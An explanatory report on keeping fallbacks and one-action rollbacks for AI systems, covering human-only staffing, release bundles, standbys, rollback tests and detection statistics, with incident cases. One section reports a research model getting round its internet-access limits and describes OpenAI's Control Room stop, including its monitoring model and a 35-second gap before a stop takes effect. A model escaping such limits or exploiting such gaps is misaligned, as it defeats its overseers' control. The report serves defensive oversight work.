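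Working independently of the AI therefore takes preparation. CISA recommends that industrial staff learn to check the AI against other sources, such as temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. An insurance office could similarly keep the original documents within easy reach, so that staff don't have to rely on summaries the AI wrote earlier.

Human-only operation also requires an accurate list of where the firm uses AI. Shelby notes that AI often enters a firm inside a supplier's product, or because one team has added it to a process, and never appears in the firm's records. A bank could switch off its main model and believe it was in human-only operation while another model was still sorting the queue.

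If the operator really has removed every model, nobody needs to trust an approval of one. This is the strongest of the five premises, and it is a good reason to switch to human-only operation when an approval expires and no other approved configuration exists. The people doing the work still need some approval of their own, covering recent training, access to the right records, and the authority to decide.

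### When slow work causes harm

When people work slowly, their mistakes spread more slowly, but everyone has to wait. Waiting can do considerable harm, as Waymo's robotaxis showed on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

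Software was still driving the cars, so this was not human-only operation, but the confirmation rule worked like a small human fallback because a person decided the uncertain cases. Waymo had adopted the rule out of caution early in its deployment, and it had been effective in smaller outages. The company did not say it was adapting the rule to the current size of its service until after the blackout.

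Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that some traffic signals had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5.55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops were unrelated to dark signals, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

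The remaining stops still caused serious problems. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

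Self-driving cars normally need human help at different times and for unrelated reasons, so a modest team can respond promptly to all of them. In a blackout, many cars need help at once. Switching off an AI system that handles many cases has the same effect, because all of its cases go to people on the same day. Average demand is therefore a poor guide to how many people the operator will need.

Waymo's technical changes mostly reduce the need for human help. An alert now warns the company when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly rise, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders can't judge how well it would handle the next surge.

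Some tasks must be done too quickly for a person to take over, such as a payment system that must answer in 300 milliseconds. CISA also advises caution where AI directly controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. For tasks like these, fixed rules or a conventional controller make a better immediate fallback, and people can take over whatever can wait. In other cases, a person can step in immediately. The White House gives the example of a building manager who can open the door when the card reader fails. That works because the manager is already there and the job takes a few seconds.

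The blackout also showed that responsibility can be unclear even when people step in. At the March hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move stranded cars. Waymo's human fallback therefore depended partly on people who did not work for the company and had emergencies to handle.

CISA writes that "humans are responsible for functional safety", and this is true whether the AI is on or off. Switching to human-only operation makes responsibility clearer only if the people have a fair chance of deciding well. If a company switches off its AI and expects 60 clerks to handle 10,000 claims a day, each clerk has about 167 to decide, and the clerk's name on a bad decision does not reliably show who caused it.

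### Whether enough people remain

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 cases a day. Its 60 staff clear 50 cases each, or 3,000 in total, and an AI system clears the other 7,000. Human-only operation would need 200 people, 140 more than the organisation has. With only the current staff, the backlog would grow by 7,000 cases a day.

After three days, 21,000 cases would be waiting. Bringing the AI back wouldn't clear them, because the AI and the staff together can handle only the 10,000 new cases that arrive each day. If the staff then worked 20% more, they would clear an extra 600 cases a day and need 35 days to catch up.

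The figure of 200 could be too high, because organisations tend to give AI the easier cases. If each person could clear 100 of those a day, the 7,000 would take only 70 more people, for a total of 130. The figure could also be too low, because AI tools that find documents or draft letters may already be helping staff work faster. If each person could clear only 40 cases a day without those tools, the organisation would need 250 people.

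Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, misjudged how many people it needed even while its AI was running. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, the Augusta-Margaret River Times reported. Staff said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

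In August the bank reversed its decision. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the staff choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role or leaving with a payment.

Both sides' figures on calls could be right, since the bot could take 2,000 calls a week while total demand grew by more than that. According to the Finance Sector Union, managers admitted that they had not properly considered that calls would keep increasing for several months. The 45 jobs were a small part of a contact centre workforce of about 2,400, so the bank could presumably have coped with a failure of the bot with or without them. But it had calculated how many people it needed by assuming that the bot would be working and using a forecast that was wrong within weeks. Planning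 a human-only fallback requires calculating how many people are needed when the bot is off and calls are high.

Shelby's framework for British financial firms is meant to make them do that second count. In Shelby's view, a fallback that a firm has documented but not resourced is not a control. A human fallback counts only if it has staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough. If the firm has closed the manual process or let it deteriorate, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional", regardless of the firm's records.

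The framework sorts AI systems into four tiers by how critical they are to an important service and by what could replace them. A system is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable time and effort. It is degradable if the service could continue in a reduced or non-AI form, such as a manual process, within the level of disruption the firm has decided it can tolerate. It is irreducible if there is no workable fallback.

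| Tier | Criticality | What could replace the AI | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Nothing (irreducible) | Seek assurance from the provider, plan for exit and continuity, inform the board, and work to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | A reduced service or another model (degradable or substitutable) | Decide how much disruption is tolerable and rehearse the switch regularly |
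| 3 | Low | Nothing (irreducible) | Contain and monitor the system, and watch for its spread into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Another model (substitutable) | Apply standard monitoring and change control |

A chatbot belongs in Tier 2 if the firm still has a contact centre that can take all its calls. If the firm then shrinks the contact centre to save money, the chatbot moves into Tier 1, even though the AI has not changed and nobody has decided to accept the extra risk.

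Shelby presents the tiers as a qualitative tool and illustrates them with simplified examples, so they don't show how many real fallbacks are fictional. The tiers are also too coarse for many real cases. For example, the 60 people in the calculation above can do 30% of the work, and whether this makes the AI degradable or irreducible depends on whether the other 70% can wait.

### Keeping people able to take over

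Reserve staff are the most direct remedy and the most expensive. To close the whole gap, the organisation in the example would need 140 of them, more than twice its present team, and they would have little to do on a normal day. Paying them would probably cancel the savings from using AI. The organisation could spend less by calling back people who used to do the job and now work elsewhere in the organisation. Forty of them would raise capacity to 5,000 cases a day, so the backlog would grow by 5,000 a day instead of 7,000. Their own departments would have to manage without them, and they would need regular practice to stay useful.

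Triage makes better use of the existing staff. If 2,500 of the 10,000 daily cases are urgent, 60 people can clear them all on the day they arrive and have time for 500 others. The remaining 7,000 wait, possibly for weeks, so this works only for a short failure or for cases that can be delayed. Someone has to decide the order in advance, and the sorting can't depend on the AI that has failed. A simple rule such as "medical claims first" is crude, but it will still work when the AI is down. The White House recommends more human staff where an automated system has more power over people's rights and opportunities, and the same principle is a sensible basis for ordering cases. It also recommends that organisations publish average and maximum waiting times, which would show who bears the delay.

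Regular work without AI keeps people in practice and shows how good they still are. The organisation could randomly assign 5% of the AI's 7,000 daily cases to people who see no AI output. Those 350 cases a day would require seven more full-time staff. Their work would provide the up-to-date human error rate that the organisation needs to judge whether people would be safer than a faulty AI.

The practice may also harm the people whose cases it uses. If staff make mistakes 2 percentage points more often than the AI, 350 cases a day will produce seven extra mistakes daily. Having the AI check each person's decision before it takes effect can prevent most of these. Staff may then take less care because they expect the AI to catch errors, so it makes sense to keep some work fully unaided where mistakes do little harm.

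Practice might not be enough to preserve skill, either. The Polish doctors were already doing some examinations without AI, and their detection rate fell in those examinations. If AI caused the drop, regular unaided work did not prevent it, though it did allow the researchers to see it.

A timed drill tests the whole switch to human-only operation. The operator turns off the AI and records how long it takes before people are handling every urgent case, how many cases each person clears in an hour, how many they get wrong, and which of their other tools stop working. In the example, a full-day drill would add 7,000 cases to the queue, and staff working 20% more would need almost 12 days to clear them. A drill of one hour in an eight-hour day would add 875 cases, which they could clear in about a day and a half. The short drill is enough to find a missing password or a blank screen, but it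 can't show how people perform on the third day of a crisis. A longer drill in a single office would show more of that while keeping the backlog manageable. If mistakes could injure someone, the first drills should take place in a simulator.

There is little evidence on how often to hold drills. The Polish detection rate fell within three months of the tool's introduction, so if AI was the cause, a yearly drill could miss a loss of skill for most of a year. Quarterly drills are a reasonable starting point for important services, and the operator can adjust the interval after comparing results.

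The organisation should also revise its plan based on the results. Suppose a drill shows that the 60 staff each clear 40 cases a day without AI instead of 50. Together they can handle 2,400 cases a day, fewer than the 2,500 urgent ones, so even the triage plan fails. The organisation should then add at least three people, or fixed rules that can safely decide some of the urgent cases, before it next has to switch off the AI.

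## Building a reversion that one action can trigger

After choosing a fallback target, an operator needs a quick way to revert to it. A one-click reversion is a rollback that engineers have prepared in advance, so that one authorised action can start it without new code or a new build. The action might be a click, a typed command or a signal from a monitoring program.

How long a rollback takes depends heavily on what has to change. In July 2025, a faulty code change reached machines running some of OpenAI's models. Engineers quickly rolled it back, and OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* reports that the disruption lasted about 20 minutes for one model's API and about 35 minutes for ChatGPT's search. The GPT-4o rollback a few months earlier took around 24 hours. Replacing the default model for hundreds of millions of people is a bigger job than undoing a code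 change, but preparation can reduce some of the difference in time.

### Recording every layer as one bundle

The build starts with a release bundle, a single numbered record of every layer of the configuration. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides an agent's configuration into six parts, including the logic that coordinates the steps of a task.

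Nobody should be able to change a bundle after saving it. An engineer who wants to alter one word of the prompt creates bundle 42 and leaves bundle 41 as it was. A hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the bundle's contents, can enforce this. Changing a single character changes the hash, so an edited copy can't pass for the original.

The bundle should also specify the exact model version instead of a name like "latest", which the provider could later attach to a different model.

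Recording the layers together matters because reverting one of them can create a combination that nobody has tested. Suppose a company changes its chatbot's prompt on Monday, its memory format on Wednesday and its model on Friday. On Saturday the answers are bad, and an engineer suspects the prompt. Restoring last week's prompt alone would combine it with Wednesday's memory format and Friday's model, and those three have never run together. Six layers with two versions each have 2^6 = 64 combinations, and only seven of those have run if the company changed one layer at a time.

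Sometimes one layer clearly caused the problem, and reverting the others would undo good changes. Anthropic was right to remove a single line from Claude Code's prompt and leave the rest alone. But an operator who reverts only one layer should save the result as a new bundle and test it before relying on it as a fallback.

Microsoft's Azure cloud service had an outage of eight and a half hours on 29 October 2025. According to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), customers' valid settings passed through two versions of the control software and came out in a form that triggered a hidden bug. Microsoft had a snapshot of a good configuration and released changes in stages, but it had no test that covered both versions at once.

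Some settings should stay outside the bundle. If an operator cancels an agent's stolen password on Thursday, a rollback to Tuesday's bundle must not make the password valid again. Urgent security fixes and lists of blocked users should also stay outside the bundle.

### What the recovery package adds

An exact copy of an old configuration may fail today because the data and software around it have changed. Lonkar recommends a recovery package containing the old configuration and whatever else engineers need to make it work again. Lonkar has not tried the framework on a real agent, but each item in the package addresses a plausible cause of a failed rollback.

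| Item in the package | What it is for | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous configuration | Restoring every layer together | Engineers rebuild it from memory and miss a setting |
| Memory compatibility information | Showing whether the old version can read memory in its present format | The old version crashes or misreads users' histories |
| Tool and API versions | Matching the agent's requests to the software that receives them | The agent sends requests that its tools no longer accept |
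| Feature flags | Restoring the switches that turn parts of the software on or off | A flag activates the wrong code, as at Knight Capital |
| Routing state | Restoring the rules for which requests go where | Some users stay on the faulty version |
| Migration steps | Converting data back in the right order | Engineers work out the conversion during the emergency |

For the system's memory, Lonkar suggests either restoring a saved copy or applying a migration (a conversion of stored data) that engineers can reverse. Restoring a copy from four days ago means users lose all the correct memories stored since then. Reversing the migration keeps those memories, along with anything false that the faulty version stored.

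Databases cause similar trouble. Suppose a new release stores a customer's name in two columns instead of one, and the engineers delete the old column. If they roll back, the old release will fail when it tries to read that column. paddo advises adding the new columns before removing the old one, and keeping both layouts working until nobody expects to go back.

Engineers also have to protect old bundles from automatic deletion. On 19 October 2025, two copies of the same program were updating internet addresses at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. One copy stalled, then resumed and applied an out-of-date plan after the other had already applied a newer one. The second copy's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, which was live. paddo reports that a major database service was down for nearly three hours and that other services were affected for about fourteen hours. Before deleting a bundle,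 a clean-up routine should check that it is neither live nor a fallback target.

### Keeping the target loaded

Loading a large model onto servers takes time, so reverting to a target that exists only in storage is slow. A warm standby is a target already loaded onto running machines. It can take over in seconds, but if it has to handle all the traffic, it doubles the number of machines the service needs.

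The operator can limit the cost by keeping the standby only while faults in a new release are most likely to appear. If a company releases a new version every four weeks and keeps the old one fully loaded for the first week, it pays for 25% more machine time. Two days of standby would add only 7%, but OpenAI began its full rollback of GPT-4o three days after the rollout finished, when a two-day standby would already have ended.

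A smaller standby costs less, but the reversion takes longer. For example, if a service produces 1,000 outputs a minute and its standby can carry a tenth of them, engineers can move that tenth at once and reload the other machines at a steady rate over 20 minutes. During that time, the faulty version still produces about 9,000 outputs, as its rate falls from 900 a minute to zero. If that is too many, the operator can make the remaining users wait until their machines are ready.

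A standby also needs spare capacity for its first few minutes. Servers store the work they have already done on a conversation so that they don't have to process the whole text again at every turn. Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* reports that its heaviest internal users raised the share of input drawn from this stored work from 60% to 80% at peak times. At 80%, the servers process only a fifth of the input from scratch. A standby with nothing stored would have to process all of it, five times as much, just as all the users moved over.

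### Switching the traffic

With both bundles installed, reverting can be as simple as changing one setting. A router, the program that passes each request to a bundle, looks up a setting such as "live bundle: 41", and pressing the button changes 41 to 38. Engineers have to build this switch before they need it because, as paddo points out, adding one during an outage requires the kind of release that the operator is trying to avoid.

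The button must also work when much of the system is down. On 11 December 2024, new software for collecting measurements overloaded OpenAI's control plane, the part of a computing cluster that engineers use to manage the rest. This disrupted all of OpenAI's services, and the company took more than four hours to restore them all. According to besthub.dev, the engineers could not roll back quickly because they needed the control plane to do it. A one-click reversion should therefore have a second way to reach the router, with its own network connection and login.

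Changing the router's setting may not affect conversations and tasks already in progress. The operator can let them finish on the faulty version, move them to the fallback target, or end them. Letting them finish disrupts users least but lengthens the exposure time. If 1,000 open agent sessions have an average of 30 minutes left and each produces one output a minute, the faulty version would produce another 30,000 outputs after the switch. Operators that keep each session on one server to reuse stored work have to override that rule during a rollback.

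Moving a conversation to the restored model ends the user's exposure to the faulty model sooner, but the restored model will read the faulty model's earlier answers and may continue in the same way. The operator can remove those answers from what the model reads, or start a new conversation and tell the user why.

Rolling back an agent takes more care, because if the faulty version has sent a payment but not yet recorded it, the restored version might send it again. The safest approach is to keep a list of completed steps and switch versions between steps. If the current step could do serious harm, the operator should stop it immediately and have someone check how far it got.

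### Checking and recording the switch

The faulty version may still be running after the setting is changed. The simplest check is to label every output with the number of the bundle that produced it, then count the outputs from the faulty bundle until there are none. This also reveals machines that missed the change. Saved replies need labels too, because a service that reuses its replies to common questions can keep sending the faulty version's replies for days.

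The operator should then run the inputs that caused the failure through the live service many times, and watch error rates and waiting times as the load arrives. If the target is failing under the load, the operator should move to the second target.

When a trial release ends in a rollback, Lonkar suggests recording the hashes of both configurations, the start and end times, how much traffic the new version handled, the measurements and alerts, the reason for the rollback, and any actions that offset the harm. An operator should also record who or what started the rollback and how long each stage took. The record should be on a separate system, and a fault there shouldn't block the rollback.

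### A data file that stopped Cloudflare

Many companies have a careful rollback process for code but send new data and settings to every machine without one. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had its worst outage since 2019 this way on 18 November 2025.

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a feature file, which lists the traits it uses to make the estimate. A program rebuilt the file every five minutes to keep up with new bots. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC, and the query that builds the file then began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features. The new file exceeded the limit of 200, and the software that passes on customers' traffic crashed. Customers saw the first errors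 at 11:28.

Engineers needed two hours to find the cause. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the program sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the team suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page also failed, although it ran on separate machines.

By 13:37 the team was confident that the file was to blame, and restoring an older version was the fastest of several possible repairs. They finished testing the old file at 14:24 and had sent it everywhere by 14:30. Of the 182 minutes between the first errors and the main fix, the team spent 129 finding the cause and 53 on the reversion. Sending out the old file took only six of those 53 minutes, and a prepared reversion might have saved most of the other 47.

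The engineers also had to stop the program that was producing the bad files, because it could have replaced the good file within five minutes. An AI system that automatically updates its own memory or the documents it searches would have the same problem, so the button should pause those updates too.

Before engineers restart such automation, they should discard or recheck any changes that were queued during the pause. OpenAI describes an incident in which a safety mechanism had paused some changes to its computing capacity, but other programs kept adding changes to the queue based on old information. When the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at once and took several of the programs that run its models out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

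Cloudflare's previous traffic software would have been a poor fallback. It kept running with the bad file but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also turned away many real visitors. Engineers still moved two services to it at 13:05 because it did less harm there than the new software. Most customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a Cloudflare product that had failed. After the fix, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard until about 15:30.

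A second global outage followed on 5 December. sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026) attributes it to a setting that switched off an internal testing tool. The setting reached every machine within seconds, without a trial on a small group or automatic rollback. Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, wrote afterwards that data and general configuration need the same protections as software, including health checks and quick rollback (quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*).

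By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished the work that it says would have prevented both outages. The work had its own risks, and Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026 after engineers automated a manual task as part of the same safety programme.

### Control Room, a button for research models

In November 2026, OpenAI described Control Room, a central stop button it has built for its research models. An incident on 20 September, in which a research model got round the limits on its internet access, shows the need for one. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, at 10:02, and that a person acknowledged it at 10:05. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand at 12:34.

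According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job that uses a model's output, including training, evaluation and data processing. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), sets out how a stop works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in a job.
2. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or, if the risk is high enough, pauses the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
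3. The next time the job requests output, the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The engine rejects the request, so the model can't produce anything more for that job.

A research job can involve many programs on many machines, and an order to shut them all down may miss some. If the inference engine checks permission, any program left running can't get more output from the model once permission is withdrawn.

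The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engine temporarily stores permission results instead of querying Control Room on every request. A job that has just lost its permission can continue until the stored result expires. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

A model that produces 1,000 outputs a minute would produce 152,000 in the 152 minutes between the September alert and the manual stop, and about 583 in 35 seconds. If the alert took the full 15 minutes, the model would also have produced 15,000 outputs before the alert, or 96% of the new total of 15,583. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would therefore help much less than a faster alert.

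Control Room also fails closed. If it becomes unreachable or breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engine rejects all requests from the jobs Control Room protects until Control Room is working again. 凤凰网 reports that this protection covers all research on OpenAI's frontier models and that the company is extending it to other research.

This is a sensible choice for research, where a false stop wastes time and money but doesn't interrupt service to customers. It would suit a hospital's triage system less well. According to sysdesign-wiki, Cloudflare's new default is to "fail stale", which for a feature file would mean continuing to use the last one that worked. That helps when a new file is unusable, but not when the configuration already running is the dangerous one.

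OpenAI's public products have a separate process for withdrawing a model. They also need a replacement for it, which Control Room doesn't provide because its fallback is to stop the model entirely. Control Room also can't take back a message that the model has already sent.

### The case against rollback buttons

Some web engineers think a rollback button is a bad idea. Their main argument is that a running website has no old version to go back to. The site consists of its code and everything the code has affected, including databases, caches and users' browsers, and a rollback restores only the code. Suppose a new release mistakenly writes a word in a field where the old release expects a number. When errors appear, someone rolls back, and the old release crashes when it reads that field. Switching to the new version and back might even destroy data that was safe before.

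These engineers also worry that developers who believe they can undo any mistake may take bigger risks, and that someone in a panic may press a prominent rollback button without thinking. They would rather install new code switched off, turn it on for a few users at a time, keep switches for individual features, and correct faults with small new releases. They would use a full rollback only as a last resort.

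They are right about the hidden changes, and the problem is worse for agents, which write to their own memory and to other organisations' systems. This is a strong argument against a button that reverts only code, and a reason to prepare a full recovery package. But some suggested alternatives have the same weakness. As paddo notes, switching off a feature doesn't help if the older code needs a database column that engineers have deleted. Cloudflare's December outage also began when someone switched something off.

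Small corrective releases are also less useful for AI models than for ordinary software, because engineers can't reliably correct a tendency in a model's weights in minutes, as they sometimes can with a line of code. OpenAI tried a quick correction to ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 but still had to roll back the model the next day.

There is little evidence on whether automatic rollback makes engineers careless. paddo reports that Stripe, a payments company, made 5,978 releases of its payments software in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them (18%), while its reliability stayed above 99.999%. So a service can be very reliable even with frequent rollbacks. But Stripe has not said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms, and the figures can't show whether its engineers would have been more careful without automatic rollback. Releasing changes gradually protects more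 directly against careless ones, because a bad release does far less harm before engineers notice it if it has reached only 1% of users.

On balance, the button is worth building for any release that engineers have shown they can reverse. Some releases will fail that test, for example because they convert data into a format the old version can't read. For those, the button should do something else, such as switch the system to a read-only mode, and the screen should show the person pressing it what it will do.

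### Testing the button

OpenAI had an automatic shutdown in September 2026, but it failed when the company needed it. AWS's guidance for people who run agents, *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, lists untested rollbacks as a common mistake. It recommends defining and testing a rollback for every type of change and repeating the tests quarterly. These tests check the rollback mechanism and need few people, so they can run much more often than staff drills.

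A useful test recreates the conditions of a real failure:

- Let the new version run for long enough to write memories and other data, then revert and check that the old version can read them.
- Run both versions at once, as will happen during the switch, and look for errors that neither produces alone.
- Revert at the busiest hour's load, with no stored work on the standby machines.
- Keep long conversations and half-finished agent tasks open, and check that no agent repeats a step.
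- Block the usual login page and control plane, and use the second route.
- Leave automatic updates on, and check that the button pauses them before they can overwrite the restored data.
- Make one machine miss the change, and see whether the output labels reveal it.
- Time each stage, from pressing the button to the last output from the withdrawn version.

The first tests should run on a copy of the system. Later ones should include the live service, starting with about 1% of its traffic, because copies rarely have the same load, data or permissions.

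A passed test shows that the operator could move from one particular bundle to another within the recorded time, under the test's conditions. It doesn't measure whether anyone would notice a failure in time or whether the fallback target behaves well. The result also goes out of date when someone changes the memory format, a tool or the router, so the operator should test again after any such change instead of waiting for the next quarter.

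Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a rollback button is reliable. A button that fails one time in ten has about a 66% chance (0.9^4) of passing four quarterly tests in a row. To be 95% confident that it fails less often than that, an operator needs 29 passes in a row, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. That takes more than seven years of quarterly tests but less than seven months of weekly ones. Stripe's engineers see about three real rollbacks a day. An operator with few releases can get some of the same practice by automatically moving a small share of traffic to the fallback target and back every week.

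## Deciding when to revert, and who decides

Deciding to roll back often takes longer than the rollback itself, as it did with GPT-4o. Operators can shorten this delay by agreeing on triggers, which are conditions that start a rollback or a decision about one. But the fastest signals miss the most typical AI failures, which can take hours or weeks to detect.

### What each signal catches, and how late it arrives

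Software can count crashes, timeouts and rejected requests within seconds. These counts reveal a broken service but not a fluent wrong answer, so an operator can also count the side effects of bad answers. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests monitoring agents for failed tool calls, unusual token use and actions outside their permitted scope. If an agent's failed tool calls triple after an update, something is probably wrong, even if nobody has read its output yet.

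People or another AI model can catch wrong answers directly by grading a random sample of outputs against a written standard. This takes hours when the fault is small, and it finds only the kinds of fault that the standard covers.

Drift measures compare today's data with data from an earlier period. For example, a bank might notice that far more of its loan applicants are under 25 than last year. The comparison takes little work because nobody has to grade the model's outputs. But in *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle*, Arnold, Boston and colleagues at IBM (2020) warn that a change in the inputs doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate, so these measures can give many false alarms. They also point out that automatic rollback needs a meaningful signal of quality, which many deployed models lack. Their remedy was to train a second model to estimate the first one's accuracy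 on ungraded traffic, and to watch business results such as sales. The estimate helps only if the second model handles the new inputs better than the first.

User complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but there are always some complaints, so an increase takes time to stand out. Even when the increase is clear, a developer may not act on it. Users told Anthropic that Claude Code felt less intelligent soon after it lowered the default amount of reasoning in March 2026. The company first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the new default. Anthropic restored the old default only after more users complained.

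Experts can be uneasy about a model before launch, as they were at OpenAI with GPT-4o. The Decoder reported afterwards that behavioural problems would block future launches. An operator can also quantify this unease by showing testers pairs of answers, one from each version, without telling them which version wrote which. If they pick the new version as the more flattering one in 15 of 20 pairs, the result is hard to dismiss, because guessing would produce 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

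| Signal | Usual delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Error counts | Seconds to minutes | Miss wrong answers in the right format |
| Graded samples | Minutes for a large fault, hours or days for a small one | Miss faults that the marking standard leaves out |
| Drift measures | Hours to days | Often give an alarm when accuracy hasn't changed |
| User complaints | Days to weeks | Hard to tell from the usual level, and absent if users like the fault |
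| Expert unease | Sometimes before launch | Easy to overrule without a measurement |

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows how nearly all of these signals can fail at once.

On 5 August, the first bug began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, while others noticed nothing.

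The second bug came from a faulty setting on 25 August. It occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so an answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug appeared at almost the same time, when engineers rewrote the code that chooses the next token. They removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on batch size and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

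Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from normal variation and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the problem looked like random deterioration. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

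Once engineers identified a cause, they could act quickly. They rolled back the second bug on 2 September, after 8 days. They rolled back the third on 4 September for the model Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3, where user reports fitted the same bug. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled it back there too, as a precaution. The routing bug needed a repair, which they first deployed on 4 September, after 30 days. The repair took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud platform, and it was still being deployed to Amazon's when the company published its account.

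Anthropic responded by writing more sensitive evaluations, adding a test for unexpected characters, and promising to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. An operator could also keep a single timestamped list of every change, including routine ones, and check it whenever complaints rise. On 29 August, such a list would have placed the traffic change among the most likely causes.

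Despite these measures, detection was slow in spring 2026. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the memory-clearing bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing versions meant for the public. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It now plans "soak periods", in which a change that might reduce quality must run under observation before wider release.

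### How many outputs an operator has to grade

Suppose a system normally makes errors in 2% of its outputs, and an operator wants to know whether an update has raised this to 3%. The operator accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of catching a real rise. The number of graded outputs needed is about

n = [(2.326 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 1.282 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.02)]² ≈ 2,960

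The two square roots measure how much the result of a single output varies at each error rate. The multipliers, 2.326 and 1.282, come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 1% and the 90%. Halving the rise of one percentage point roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed, because the rise is in the denominator and the whole expression is squared.

Among 2,960 outputs, the operator would expect 59 errors at the old rate and 89 at the new one. A sensible rule is to raise the alarm at 77 errors. If graders can mark 500 outputs an hour, grading the sample takes about six hours. In that time, a service that produces 1,000 outputs a minute would produce 360,000, including about 3,600 more errors than at the old rate.

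A severe fault shows up much sooner. If the error rate jumped from 2% to 10%, about 100 graded outputs would be enough to detect it, and the graders could grade them in 12 minutes.

The same arithmetic shows why Anthropic's routing bug was hard to detect. If misrouting adds 20 percentage points to a request's chance of an error, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall error rate from 2% to 2.16%. Detecting that increase takes about 102,000 graded outputs, or more than eight days of grading. Misrouting 16% of requests raises the rate to 5.2%, which takes only about 400 outputs to detect. Even at 0.8%, the operator could have found the fault by counting errors separately for each type of server, because the error rate on the wrong servers would have been 22%.

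Grading mistakes also increase the number of outputs the operator needs. If graders wrongly mark 3% of good outputs as errors, the apparent error rates become 4.9% and 5.9%, and the operator needs about 6,900 outputs to tell them apart.

If an operator runs a test with a 1% false-alarm rate four times a day, the chance of at least one false alarm over a month's 120 tests is about 70% (1 − 0.99^120). Cutting the rate to 0.1% reduces false alarms to about one a year, but it raises the sample to about 4,240 outputs and the wait to eight and a half hours. A reasonable compromise is to let the looser test alert a person and reserve the stricter one for automatic rollback.

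### When a suspicion is strong enough

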